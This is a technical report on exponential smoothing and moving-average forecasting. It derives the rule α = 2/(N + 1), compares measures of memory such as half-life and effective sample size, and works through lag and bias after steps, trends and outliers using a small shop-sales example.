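# Exponential smoothing and moving windows: how fast a forecast should forget old data

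## The two forecasts and the setting each one needs

Exponential smoothing and the moving average are two of the simplest ways to forecast a series of numbers from its own past. A shop, for example, can use either one to forecast next week's sales of an item by averaging its past weekly sales. The methods differ in how much weight they give each past week, and each has one main setting that determines those weights.

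Forecasting is difficult because a sales record mixes the level with noise. The level is the underlying mean of the series at a given time, or what the shop would currently sell in a typical week. Noise is the week-to-week scatter around the level, and it doesn't help predict next week's sales. The forecaster sees only the sum of the two. If the level never moved, it would make sense to average every week on record, because noise cancels in a long average. If there were no noise, last week's sales would be the level, and older figures would be useless. Many real series fall between these extremes. *Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014), a set of course notes from Duke University, describes series that vary randomly around a local mean, which itself drifts gradually and in no systematic way. Both methods make sense for such series, but in their basic forms neither allows for a steady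 trend or a seasonal pattern.

### The moving average

A moving average adds up the latest N observations and divides by N. The number N is the window length. Writing yₜ for the observation in period t, the forecast for period t + 1 is

(yₜ + yₜ₋₁ + yₜ₋₂ + …, N terms in all) / N.

Every observation inside the window has weight 1/N, and everything older has weight zero. When a new observation arrives, the oldest one drops out, so the average changes by the new value minus the dropped value, divided by N. An unusual value therefore makes the forecast jump when it enters the window and jump back when it leaves N periods later, even if nothing unusual happens then. Nau considers this second jump a defect of the method.

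### Simple exponential smoothing, written three ways

Exponential smoothing has no window. It keeps a running estimate of the level, Lₜ, and after each observation it mixes the new value with the old estimate:

Lₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)Lₜ₋₁.

Here α, the smoothing parameter, is a number between 0 and 1, and the forecast for period t + 1 is simply Lₜ. This is the recursive form. Multiplying out the bracket and collecting terms gives the error-correction form:

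Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + α(yₜ − Lₜ₋₁).

Lₜ₋₁ was the forecast for period t, so the bracket is the error of that forecast. The new forecast is the old one plus a fraction α of that error. Nau interprets α as the share of the error that the forecaster attributes to a lasting change in the level, with the rest treated as a one-off.

The third form comes from substituting the recursion into itself. Lₜ₋₁ is αyₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)Lₜ₋₂, and so on back to the start of the record. With λ for 1 − α, the result is

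Lₜ = α(yₜ + λyₜ₋₁ + λ²yₜ₋₂ + … + λᵗ⁻¹y₁) + λᵗL₀.

So the forecast is a weighted sum of every past observation and the starting value, L₀. Each period multiplies an observation's weight by λ, the forgetting factor, and "exponential" refers to this geometric decline. The weights on the observations add up to 1 − λᵗ, and the starting value has the remaining λᵗ. Winters (1960), in *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*, made the same substitution and noted that the forecast uses the whole sales history but the user has to keep only one number.

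### Ten weeks by hand

Suppose the shop's sales over ten weeks were 51, 48, 50, 47, 53, 49, 51, 58, 61 and 60. Sales seem to have risen around week 8, though three high weeks are weak evidence.

With a window of N = 9, the forecast is the average of the last nine weeks of sales. Sales in weeks 1 to 9 add up to 468, so the forecast for week 10 is 52. Sales in week 10 turn out to be 60. This value replaces the 51 from week 1, which raises the average by (60 − 51)/9 = 1, so the forecast for week 11 is 53.

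For exponential smoothing, we use α = 0.2, which roughly corresponds to a nine-week window under a conversion rule derived in the next section. The recursion needs a starting value, so we use the first observation, 51, for now.

| Week | Sales | Forecast for the week | Error | New level (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 51.00 | 0.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 | 48 | 51.00 | −3.00 | 50.40 |
| 3 | 50 | 50.40 | −0.40 | 50.32 |
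| 4 | 47 | 50.32 | −3.32 | 49.66 |
| 5 | 53 | 49.66 | +3.34 | 50.32 |
| 6 | 49 | 50.32 | −1.32 | 50.06 |
| 7 | 51 | 50.06 | +0.94 | 50.25 |
| 8 | 58 | 50.25 | +7.75 | 51.80 |
| 9 | 61 | 51.80 | +9.20 | 53.64 |
| 10 | 60 | 53.64 | +6.36 | 54.91 |

The forecast for week 11 is 54.91 in all three forms. Any row can be used to check the first two forms against each other. In week 10, the recursive form gives 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 53.64 = 54.91, and the error-correction form gives 53.64 + 0.2 × 6.36 = 54.91. The weighted sum starts with 0.2 × 60 + 0.16 × 61 + 0.128 × 58 and continues back to week 1. The ten observations contribute 49.43 and the starting value contributes 0.8¹⁰ × 51 = 5.48, for a total of 54.91.

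This forecast is nearly two units above the moving average because it gives more weight to the three newest weeks, which happen to be the high ones here. The window gives each of its nine weeks a weight of 0.111, so those three weeks get a third of the total. Exponential smoothing gives them 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, starting with the newest, which is almost half the total. It gives each of the six weeks before that less weight than the window does, and leaves 0.134 for everything older than nine weeks. Whether its forecast is better depends on whether the rise lasts, and we can't tell that from ten numbers.

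### Where to start, and how long the start matters

A moving average of nine terms gives no forecast until nine observations are available. Exponential smoothing gives one from the first week, but the user has to supply the starting level, L₀. The first observation is a common choice. According to *Methods and formulas for Single Exponential Smoothing*, the statistics package Minitab averages the first six observations instead. For the shop, that average is 49.67, and using it would lower the week 11 forecast only slightly, from 54.91 to 54.77.

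Zero is a poor starting value, even for a new product with no sales before its launch. It would put the shop's forecast at 10.2 after week 1 and only 33.6 after week 5. Zehna (1966), in *Some Remarks on Exponential Smoothing*, a report for the US Naval Postgraduate School, explained that when the recursion starts from zero, the weights on the real observations add up to less than one, so the estimate of a constant positive level is too low. Zehna also sharply criticized the textbook by Robert G. Brown, who had developed the method, complaining that Brown had weighted the starting observation differently in early papers and in the book, and had presented results that hold only for long records as if they always held.

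Zehna and a colleague had earlier worked out a remedy for short records, which was to drop the starting value and divide each observation's weight by the sum of those weights. For the shop, this gives a forecast of 49.43 divided by 0.893, or 55.38.

The starting value's weight after t periods is λᵗ, so it matters for longer when α is small. With α = 0.2, the weight is 11% after ten periods and falls below 1% after 21. With α = 0.05, it is still 60% after ten periods, more than the weight of all the data together, and takes 90 periods to fall below 1%. Choosing the starting value carefully therefore matters most when smoothing is heavy.

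### The two extremes, and what is wrong with each

With N = 1 or α = 1, both methods repeat the last observation, which is 60 for the shop. At the other extreme, a window covering all ten weeks gives the overall mean, 52.8. Exponential smoothing with a tiny α approaches that mean only if it uses Zehna's rescaled weights or starts at the mean. Otherwise the forecast stays close to the starting value, which hardly fades when α is small. With α = 0.01 and a start of 51, the forecast for week 11 is 51.18, whereas the rescaled version gives 52.91.

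We need three terms to explain what is wrong with the extremes. A forecast's error is the actual value minus the forecast. The *bias* is the average error over many forecasts made in similar circumstances. The *variance* of the errors is their average squared distance from that average. The *mean squared error* is the average of the squared errors, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

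Suppose one forecaster misses by +3, +3, +5 and +5. The bias is 4, the variance is 1, and the mean squared error is 16 + 1 = 17. Another misses by −5, −3, +3 and +5. The bias is 0 and the variance is 17, so the mean squared error is also 17. The two score the same, even though the first is consistently too low and the second is erratic but right on average. The first would be easy to correct if its forecasts stayed too low. When the level wanders they don't, and the forecaster rarely knows in advance whether the next one will be too low or too high.

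Even a forecaster who knew the level exactly would miss next week's sales by that week's noise. The setting can change only the error in estimating the level. A forecast that repeats the last value uses the most recent data, but it includes all the noise in that one observation. Averaging over a long past removes most of the noise, but the level may have changed during that time.

Nau shows both failures on one series of about a hundred values whose local mean rises and falls in slow waves. Forecasting with the overall mean gave a typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of 121, and forecasting with the last value gave 122. The overall mean was too high for many periods and then too low for many more, while the last value followed every jump one period late and zigzagged with the noise. A moving average of five terms reduced the typical error to 102, and exponential smoothing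 with α = 0.3 reduced it to 98.

The overall mean in this example also shows why the definition of bias says "in similar circumstances". Its errors average zero over the whole record, but at any one point in the wave it was wrong in a predictable direction, which is the kind of bias that matters when a level moves.

### From submarines to spare parts

Exponential smoothing began as a way to aim depth charges. Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* (2005) traces it to 1944, when Brown, an analyst working for the US Navy on antisubmarine warfare, had to build a model for tracking submarines' locations. The Navy fed the location data into a mechanical computing device, which estimated a submarine's velocity and how far ahead of it a destroyer should aim. Brown's model was essentially simple exponential smoothing of a continuous signal.

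In the early 1950s he adapted the idea to data that arrive period by period, and one of his first uses for it was forecasting demand for Navy spare parts. According to Gardner, the saving in data storage persuaded the Navy. A nine-term moving average needs nine stored values for every part, while exponential smoothing needs one. That difference mattered to an organisation with a very long parts list and 1950s machines, and exponential smoothing spread throughout the Navy's inventory systems during that decade.

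Charles Holt independently developed similar methods, also with Navy money, and extended them to trends and seasons. His 1957 memorandum went unpublished until 2004. In a memoir, Holt (2004) wrote that the work began because of a widespread need for a feasible way to forecast sales of individual products. In 1960, Winters tested Holt's version with both trends and seasons on sales of a cooking utensil, sales of one size and colour of paint, and a count of cellars dug for prefabricated houses. It forecast more accurately than the better of two conventional methods and stored less data, but took slightly more computing time.

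None of this explained why the method should work. The economist Milton Friedman had proposed in 1956 that consumers forecast their income with the same geometrically weighted sum, but he defended the idea only as plausible. In 1960, as QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* recounts, John F. Muth reversed the problem and asked what kind of series would make this forecast the best available. His answer was a series whose level follows a random walk and is observed through independent noise, a case that a later section covers.

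### A warning about letters

Gardner complained of an "appalling variety of notation" in this literature, and of authors who change theirs from one paper to the next. Gardner and Nau write α for the weight on the newest observation, Winters writes A, and QuantEcon's lecture uses K. Zehna writes β for 1 − α, while Nau uses β for a second smoothing parameter, for the trend.

The letter λ causes the most confusion because it has two opposite meanings in wide use. In this report λ is the forgetting factor, 1 − α, as it is in much work on financial risk. In quality control λ usually stands for the weight on the newest observation, which is α here. Entering a forgetting factor of 0.8 as α moves the shop's forecast from 54.91 to 60.02, very close to the last week's sales. A quick test for an unfamiliar formula or program is to set the parameter to 1. The parameter is α if the forecast then repeats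 the last observation, and λ if the forecast never moves from its starting value.

Time labels vary too. Stata's manual page *tssmooth exponential* uses Sₜ for the estimate made after the observation for period t has come in. NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing* labels the same quantity Sₜ₊₁, because it forecasts period t+1. Anyone who scores forecasts against outcomes has to match each forecast to the period it predicts. Being off by one period can mean comparing an observation with an estimate that already includes it, which makes the errors look smaller than they were.

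## Converting a forgetting parameter into a window length

The shop's nine-week window and its smoothing parameter of 0.2 matched under the rule α = 2/(N + 1). We can derive this rule by choosing the α that makes the data in both forecasts equally old on average, or the α that lets the same amount of noise into both. Both methods give the same answer, so the rule is a safe default for converting between a window and exponential smoothing. Mistakes usually come from treating other measures of memory as window lengths when they have different scales. The most common of these, 1/(1 − λ), is only about half the length of the matching window.

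### Matching the average age

Count the newest observation as age 0, the one before it as age 1, and so on. A moving average gives weight 1/N to each age from 0 to N − 1, so the average age of its data is

(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) / N = (N − 1)/2.

For the nine-week window that is 4 weeks.

Exponential smoothing gives weight αλᵏ to the observation of age k, provided the record is long enough for the starting value to have faded. Call the average age A. The newest observation has weight α and age 0. The remaining weight, λ, follows the same geometric pattern one period further back, so its average age is A + 1. Therefore A = λ(A + 1), which gives

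A = λ/(1 − λ) = (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.2 this is also 4 weeks. To find the general rule, set (1 − α)/α equal to (N − 1)/2 and add 1 to both sides. The result is 1/α = (N + 1)/2, or

α = 2/(N + 1), and in the other direction N = 2/α − 1.

Some texts count the newest observation as one period old, because it will be that old when the period being forecast arrives. Nau does this and gets average ages of 1/α and (N + 1)/2. Both are one period larger than if the newest observation had age zero, so setting them equal gives the same rule. It is easy to mistake an average age for a window length. Nau correctly pairs α = 0.2 with a nine-term average and an average age of 5, but in the next paragraph likens the same α to a five-term average.

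### Matching the noise

Now suppose that the level is constant and that the noise is independent from period to period, with variance σ². The variance of any weighted average is then σ² times the sum of its squared weights. For the moving average that sum is N × (1/N)² = 1/N. For exponential smoothing it is

α²(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) = α²/(1 − λ²) = α/(2 − α),

where the last step uses 1 − λ² = (1 − λ)(1 + λ) = α(2 − α).

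The effective sample size is the reciprocal of this sum. It is N for the window and (2 − α)/α for exponential smoothing. Setting them equal gives N = 2/α − 1 again, with no approximation. Movellan derived the rule this way in *A Quickie on Exponential Smoothing*. Nagler, Brock and Palm (2026) use the same measure in *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series*. They note that it is often credited to Kish and that it depends mainly on the smoothing parameter and hardly at all on how much data the smoother has processed. For example, a forecast with α = 0.2 is as noisy as an average of nine observations, even after ten thousand weeks of data.

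The two derivations agree because, for both methods, the effective sample size is twice the average age plus one. This isn't true of other weighting patterns. Movellan gives the example of ten observations with weights 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, which have an effective sample size of 7.86. Their average age is 3, and a window with that average age has only seven terms, so a forecaster would have to choose between matching the age and matching the noise.

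Two assumptions behind (2 − α)/α often fail. One is a long record. With only t observations, and weights rescaled to add up to one, Movellan's formula for the effective sample size simplifies to

(2 − α)/α × (1 − λᵗ)/(1 + λᵗ).

With only ten weeks of the shop's data, the window length for α = 0.2 is 7.3 weeks instead of 9. For α = 0.05 it is 9.8 weeks instead of 39, so the forecast is little more than a plain average of the ten weeks.

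The other assumption is that the noise is independent. If high weeks tend to follow high weeks, nine observations carry less information than nine independent ones. Nagler and colleagues argue that, under standard assumptions about such dependence, the variance still scales with the reciprocal of the effective sample size. The measure is therefore still useful for comparing two settings, but σ² divided by it is no longer a reliable variance.

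### Nominal memory and the factor of two

Without the factor α, the exponential weights are 1, λ, λ² and so on, and they add up to 1/(1 − λ), or 1/α. This sum, called the nominal memory, is a reasonable measure of how far back the data reach, since it equals the average age plus one. The moving window that would behave the same way is longer. Its length is the effective sample size, (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), which is 1 + λ times the nominal memory, or nearly twice as much when λ is close to 1.

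Recent papers often call the nominal memory a window or an effective length. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026), a paper on online regression, sets λ = 0.9 and calls 1/(1 − λ) = 10 the "effective memory length" (N_eff). A moving average as noisy as exponential smoothing with λ = 0.9 would have 19 terms. The name made no practical difference there, because prediction errors in the paper's main setting were nearly the same as with no forgetting. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, likewise calls roughly 1/(1 − δ) the effective window of exponentially weighted least squares, where δ is the forgetting factor.

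The name causes trouble when exponential smoothing replaces an actual window. Suppose an analyst wants to imitate a 20-period moving average and sets λ = 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The resulting forecast has an effective sample size of 39, and its data are 19 periods old on average, compared with 9.5 for the moving average. Noise therefore adds about half as much variance to the forecast, but the forecast lags twice as far behind. The correct forgetting factor is (20 − 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.905. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (2026) uses this conversion, with a span of 20 months and a decay of 19/21, to track the variance of forecasting models' errors.

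The confusion also affects standard errors. When λ = 0.95, dividing σ² by the nominal memory makes the standard error about 40% too large.

The method in *Incremental Roseland* (Schreiber, 2026) compresses a stream of high-dimensional data into a few coordinates, which it updates batch by batch. Schreiber calls the sum of the weights the effective window and notes that the effective sample size is about twice as large. The paper uses the window for the time scale of the lag and the effective sample size for the variance.

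The paper identifies a second source of a factor of two. Its forgetting factor f multiplies the data's amplitudes, but the estimate depends on their squares, so a batch that is j updates old has weight f²ʲ. In our notation, λ is f². With f = 0.9, the nominal memory is 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3 batches, whereas putting f into the usual formula would give 10.

### Half-life and time constant

The half-life h is the number of periods it takes an observation's weight to halve. It solves λʰ = 1/2, so h = ln(1/2)/ln λ. The newest h observations carry a share 1 − λʰ of the total weight, which is also one half. Donker van Heel and Shephard (2026), in *Filtering without recursion and some of its uses in financial economics*, therefore describe the median age of the weights as one less than the half-life, counting the newest observation as age 0. The average age is higher because the weights have a long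 tail of old observations.

Luxenberg and Boyd (2024), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*, treat the half-life as the counterpart of a rolling window's length. The matching window is about 2.9 half-lives long. *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026) sets its weights by half-life in trading days and cites half-lives from a few days to several hundred. A half-life of 250 trading days, about a year, matches a window of 721 trading days, nearly three years.

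The time constant τ describes the same decay in continuous time. The weight of an observation is exp(−age/τ), so it falls to 37% after a time τ. With one observation per period, λ = exp(−1/τ), τ = −1/ln λ and h = 0.693τ. Movellan (2015), in *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing*, showed that the equal-variance window approaches 2τ as observations become more frequent. The approximation is very good even when they are sparse. For α = 0.2, 2τ is 8.96 and the exact window is 9. (That paper writes α for the forgetting factor, so its formulas look inverted beside the ones here.)

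All the measures except α are in periods in this table:

| α | Matched window N | Average age | Nominal memory | Half-life | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39 | 19 | 20 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 9 | 10 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |

A moving window must contain a whole number of terms, so none matches α = 0.3 exactly. A window of six terms corresponds to α = 0.286, and one of five terms to α = 0.333.

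Software can make it easy to pick the wrong column. The Python data library pandas accepts a span, a centre of mass, a half-life or α itself, and according to pandas' *Windowing operations* the user must specify exactly one. The span is the matched window and the centre of mass is the average age. Here is what the number 10 implies under each definition, including two that pandas does not offer by name:

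| Meaning of "10" | α | Matched window |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 0.182 | 10 |
| Nominal memory | 0.100 | 19 |
| Time constant | 0.095 | 20 |
| Average age | 0.091 | 21 |
| Half-life | 0.067 | 29 |

A colleague who reports "a memory of ten days" could mean any of these, and the longest is almost three times the shortest.

### What the match leaves unequal

A moving window and an exponential forecast with the same average age and noise variance still weight the data differently, as the shop's two forecasts did. The window puts all its weight on the last N observations, while the matched exponential forecast puts only 1 − λᴺ of its weight on them. Since N is close to 2τ, that share is about 1 − e⁻², or 86.5%, when α is small, and it is still only 87.5% at α = 0.5.

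Keeping only the last N observations to save storage discards about an eighth of the weight. Keeping 95% of the weight takes about 1.5N observations, and keeping 99% takes about 2.3N.

The newest observation has weight 2/(N + 1) in the exponential forecast, nearly double the 1/N it has in the moving window, so a single outlier moves the exponential forecast almost twice as far when it arrives.

Nau's wavy series gives some idea of how much these differences matter. The plotted forecasts from matched pairs look nearly identical, but the typical errors do not match:

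| Pair | Moving average | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| N = 3, α = 0.5 | 104 | 101 |
| N = 5, α = 0.3 | 102 | 98 |
| N = 9, α = 0.2 | 104 | 100 |
| N = 19, α = 0.1 | 118 | 106 |

Exponential smoothing did better in every pair, by far the most in the slowest, probably because recent values are more informative when the level keeps moving. With α = 0.1, half the weight is on the newest 6.6 periods, while the 19-term window gives those periods only about a third. But this is one series, and Nau computed the errors on the same data the settings were based on. The moving window could do better on a series with more outliers and less movement.

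When the level drifts, the rule also doesn't convert the best window length into the best α, because the two are related by a different formula.

### Changing the sampling interval

A forgetting parameter is specific to the sampling interval it was chosen for. If the shop applied its weekly α of 0.2 to daily sales, its matched window would shrink from nine weeks to nine days.

Anderson (1994), in *Simpler Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages with Irregular Updating Periods*, gave a simple conversion. Suppose k periods of demand arrive as one combined figure. Spread that total evenly over the k periods and apply the usual recursion once for each. Every step multiplies the weight of the old estimate by 1 − α, so after k steps it is (1 − α)ᵏ, and the average of the new periods has weight

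1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

For a shop that opens seven days a week, a daily α of 0.05 becomes a weekly α of 1 − 0.95⁷ = 0.30, and a weekly α of 0.2 becomes a daily α of 1 − 0.8^(1/7) = 0.031. Multiplying or dividing by seven is accurate enough only for small values. Multiplying a daily α of 0.2 by seven gives 1.4, whereas Anderson's formula gives 0.79.

Anderson was responding to a longer formula that F. R. Johnston had published the year before. The two formulas agree closely when α and k are small, but Johnston's weight can exceed 1, while Anderson's cannot. With α = 0.5 and k = 5, Anderson's formula gives 0.97 and Johnston's gives 1.11, which puts a negative weight on everything the forecaster knew before.

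The conversion doesn't change the half-life or the time constant in calendar time, so a half-life of 13.5 days becomes 1.9 weeks. The matched window changes very slightly, from 39 days to 5.6 weeks, which is just over 39 days. The conversion doesn't test whether that amount of memory suits the series.

### Observations at irregular times

When the gaps between observations vary, λ has to vary with them. Movellan's 2015 paper sets λ = exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the time since the previous observation. The method stores two numbers, a weighted sum of the observations and the sum of their weights. When an observation arrives, the method multiplies both sums by λ, then adds the new value to the first and 1 to the second. The estimate is the first sum divided by the second. Between observations both sums shrink in the same proportion, so the estimate doesn't change.

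An example in the pandas guide uses a half-life of four days, with readings of 0 on 1 January, 1 on 3 January and 2 on 10 January. After two days the first reading's weight has fallen to 0.707, so the estimate on 3 January is 1/1.707 = 0.586. By 10 January, seven days later, the weights of the first two readings have fallen to 0.297 of their previous values. The weighted sum is now 0.297 + 2 = 2.297, the weights add up to 1.707 × 0.297 + 1 = 1.508, and the estimate is 1.524.

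This calculation and Anderson's can give quite different weights after a gap. Suppose the shop has used α = 0.2 for a long time and its next figure comes three weeks after the last. The old weights, which added up to 5, are multiplied by 0.8³, leaving 2.56. The new figure has a weight of 1, so its share is 1/3.56, or 28%. Anderson's formula gives it 49%. That suits a single figure that averages all three weeks, because it contains three weeks of evidence. If the shop lost two weeks of records and has only the third, the smaller weight is better because 49% gives one noisy week too much influence. A Kalman filter, which derives the weights from a model of how the level moves, would treat the gap differently again. Movellan considers the filter's estimates of uncertainty an advantage over exponential smoothing, but also counts simplicity in exponential smoothing's favor.

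When a regular series has missing values, we also have to choose whether to count the gaps as periods. For the sequence 3, missing, 5, pandas counts the gap by default, so the 3 has weight (1 − α)² relative to the 5. It can also skip the gap, which gives the 3 a relative weight of 1 − α. With α = 0.2, the averages are 4.22 and 4.11 respectively. Counting the gap makes sense if the level can change while nobody is recording it, while skipping makes more sense if nothing happens in the gap, as when a market is closed.

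For a fixed time constant, observing less often also makes the estimate noisier but barely changes how far back the data reach. With a time constant of 30 days, daily readings give an effective sample size of 60 and weekly readings give 8.6, so the weekly estimate has roughly seven times the variance if each reading is equally noisy.

### Which measure to match

Before converting anyone's setting, find λ by asking how much weight an observation has compared with the one a period newer. That ratio is λ whatever the author calls the parameter, and it exposes squared factors such as Schreiber's. Then choose the measure by purpose:

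1. To replace a moving average with exponential smoothing, or the reverse, use α = 2/(N + 1). With regular observations and a long record, this matches both the average age and the noise.
2. To compare how far two forecasts trail behind a moving level, match the average age, and check that both figures count the newest observation the same way.
3. To work out a standard error, use the effective sample size. For short or irregular records, calculate it from the actual weights as the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares.
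4. To move a setting between daily, weekly and irregular data, hold the half-life or the time constant fixed in calendar time.
5. To decide how much history to store, choose the share of the weight to keep, p, and store ln(1 − p)/ln λ periods.

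## How the setting determines lag and bias

How closely a forecast follows a change depends on both the setting and the kind of change. With the matched settings α = 0.2 for exponential smoothing and N = 9 for the moving window, the two forecasts end up the same distance behind a steady trend, but they react differently to a sudden jump, an outlier or a seasonal cycle.

Both forecasts are weighted sums of past observations, so the forecast for a level plus noise is the forecast for the level alone plus an average of the noise. The average of the noise has the variance worked out earlier, whatever the level does, and the forecast for the level alone contains the lag bias. We can therefore study each disturbance on a series without noise.

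In this table, k is the number of observations since the disturbance began, and each entry describes the next forecast. The step columns show the percentage of the jump still missing from the forecast. The outlier columns show how far the outlier has pulled the forecast from the level, also in percent. The trend columns show the forecast's shortfall as a multiple of the slope.

| k | Step, α = 0.2 | Step, N = 9 | Trend, α = 0.2 | Trend, N = 9 | Outlier, α = 0.2 | Outlier, N = 9 |
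|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 89 | 1.80 | 1.89 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 51 | 67 | 2.95 | 3.33 | 13 | 11 |
| 5 | 33 | 44 | 3.69 | 4.33 | 8 | 11 |
| 7 | 21 | 22 | 4.16 | 4.89 | 5 | 11 |
| 8 | 17 | 11 | 4.33 | 5.00 | 4 | 11 |
| 9 | 13 | 0 | 4.46 | 5.00 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | 0 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.3 | 0 |

### A step

Suppose the level jumps once and stays at its new value. Exponential smoothing corrects a fraction α of its error with each observation, so after k observations the remaining bias is (1 − α)ᵏ of the step. In the moving average, k of the N terms come from the new level and the rest from the old one, so the remaining bias is 1 − k/N of the step until k reaches N, and zero from then on.

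Smoothing is closer to the new level for the first seven observations after the step. After five, for example, its forecast is off by 33% of the step and the window's by 44%. The window is closer from the eighth observation on. After the ninth it has no bias, while smoothing is still off by 13% of the step.

Henry Stern, in a 2023 article for the investment firm Alpha Architect, compared averages of this kind using two measures from control engineering. Delay time is how long the output takes to cover half of a step, and rise time, as Stern measures it, is how long it takes to cover 90%. Among averages with the same average age, smoothing had a shorter delay time than the moving average but a longer rise time. For our pair, if we interpolate between whole observations, smoothing covers half the step after 3.1 observations and 90% after 10.3, while the window takes 4.5 and 8.1.

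Summed from k = 0 onward, the remaining biases have the same total for both methods. For smoothing, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/α = 5 times the size of the step. For the window, it is 1 + 8/9 + 7/9 + … + 1/9 = (N + 1)/2, which is also 5. The bias after k observations equals the weight on data of age k or more, so the weight at age j is counted j + 1 times and the total is the average age plus one. Any two averages with the same average age therefore share this total, and if one has less bias early, it must have more later.

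### A steady trend

Suppose the level rises by b every period. Each rise is a new step of size b, and the forecast falls short by the sum of the parts of those steps it has not yet absorbed. We just found that this sum is 5b for both methods.

A direct derivation gives the same answer. Once the error of the smoothed forecast is constant, the forecast rises by b each period, as the data do. Each rise is α times the last error, so the error is b/α. For a moving window, the average of a straight line is the line's value at the middle of the window, (N − 1)/2 periods before the newest observation. The forecast is for one period after that observation, so it is too low by b(N + 1)/2. If the shop's sales grew by 2 units a week, both forecasts would settle 10 units too low.

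Both methods use the same number for every future period, so the shortfall grows with the horizon. For a forecast h periods ahead it is

b(h + (1 − α)/α) = b(h + (N − 1)/2),

which is 8b at four periods ahead and 16b at twelve. *Time Series and Forecasting* (2002), a textbook chapter, gives the window's version of this formula and illustrates the lag with simulated data. The level there starts at 10, rises by 1 a period for ten periods and then stays at 20, with noise of standard deviation 3. Applying our pair to the published numbers gives estimates of 14.8 for the window and 15.5 for smoothing at the end of the rise. Without noise they would have been 16.0 and 16.4, so most of the shortfall is lag. The chapter also states that a larger α lags more, which is backwards. Jensen's web version, *Forecasting Theory* (2004), has it the right way round.

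Raising α is a poor way to reduce this bias. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 halves the one-step shortfall, but it also cuts the effective sample size from 9 to 4, which more than doubles the variance that noise adds to the forecast. At twelve periods ahead, the shortfall falls only from 16b to 13.5b, and even α = 1 leaves a shortfall of 12b.

The usual way to correct this bias is to add a trend term. The simplest, which Nau describes for both methods, is a constant d added to each forecast. In smoothing, the new forecast is then the old one plus α times the error plus d. For the forecast to rise by b each period, the error must be (b − d)/α. This is zero if d equals b, but with α = 0.2, any mistake in d produces a bias five times as large. For the moving average, the constant has to cover the whole shortfall of 5b, because adding only b would leave the forecast short by 4b.

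Holt's method also estimates the slope from the data. After each observation, it moves the slope estimate a fraction β of the way toward the latest rise in the estimated level. It forecasts h periods ahead by adding h times the slope to the level. On a steady trend without noise, the estimates settle only when the level rises by exactly the estimated slope each period. This requires a forecast error of zero, so the shortfall disappears at every horizon.

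A method with no shortfall on a trend overshoots when the level jumps. The shortfall on a trend is the slope times the sum of the biases remaining after a unit step, so here those biases must sum to zero. Every forecast is too low just after an upward step, so this one must later be too high. In Brown's version of the method, which uses one parameter for both level and slope, a forgetting factor of 0.8 leads to an overshoot of about 17% of the step after eight or nine observations.

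Some settings make the forecast swing back and forth, and *Response-Variance Tradeoffs in Adaptive Forecasting* found that commonly used values lie in this range. *Dynamics of Exponential Smoothing with Trend and Seasonal Terms* concluded that Brown's version is critically damped, which in control engineering means it settles as fast as it can without oscillating. After a sudden, lasting change in level, the forecast must overshoot the new level, though it crosses it only once; the paper describes the response as having no overshoot. Nau prefers Holt's version because Brown's smooths the slope too lightly and tends to give unstable estimates of it. A third option, the damped trend, shrinks the slope as the horizon grows so that the forecast levels off. Gardner concluded in 2005 that applying a damped trend to every series was still difficult to beat.

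A small trend may not be worth correcting for. In Nau's wavy series, the estimated slope was about 1 unit per period, which gives a shortfall of about 5 units at α = 0.2. Squared, that shortfall accounts for about 25 of a mean squared error of about 9,900. Nau saw no compelling reason to include a trend term.

The matched forecasts have exactly equal lags only on a steady trend. Their lags differ again when the trend reverses, although Nau writes that they tend to lag turning points by exactly the same amount. Suppose a series rises by 1 a period and then falls by 1 a period. The window's level estimate peaks four periods after the series does, and smoothing's peaks after three. But the falling series drops below the window's estimate first, after 2.5 periods compared with 3.1 for smoothing, because the window's estimate climbs higher. The Alpha Architect article also found that the moving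 average had the shorter reversal time, which matters to traders who sell when a price crosses below its average.

The lag at turning points is easy to see with long windows. Macmillan's *Great Lakes water Levels*, a textbook example, compares three-year and fifteen-year moving averages of the annual levels of Lakes Michigan and Huron. The mean age of the data is one year in the three-year window and seven years in the fifteen-year window. The fifteen-year average shows the long cycles clearly but lags when the levels change direction, so the textbook advises against using it for short-term forecasting.

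### A single outlier

Suppose one observation is 100 units too high and all the others equal the level. The next smoothing forecast is 20 units too high, and the following ones are too high by 16, 12.8, 10.2 and so on. The window forecast is 11.1 units too high for nine periods, then returns to the level when the outlier leaves the window.

For both methods, these displacements add up to 100 units over time, because the weights an observation receives as it ages sum to one.

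Annual inflation rates show the same jump. A twelve-month rate is close to the sum of the latest twelve monthly price changes, so it behaves like a twelve-month window. Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 2.8 pct in May* (2026) reported that British consumer prices rose 0.2% in May 2026, the same as in May 2025. The month entering the window matched the month leaving it, so the annual rate stayed at 2.8%. If prices had risen 0.7% in May 2025, the annual rate would have fallen by about half a percentage point, even with the same 0.2% rise in May 2026. Economists call this influence of the month leaving the window a base effect. Explaining a change in any moving average requires looking at both the value that entered the window and the value that left it.

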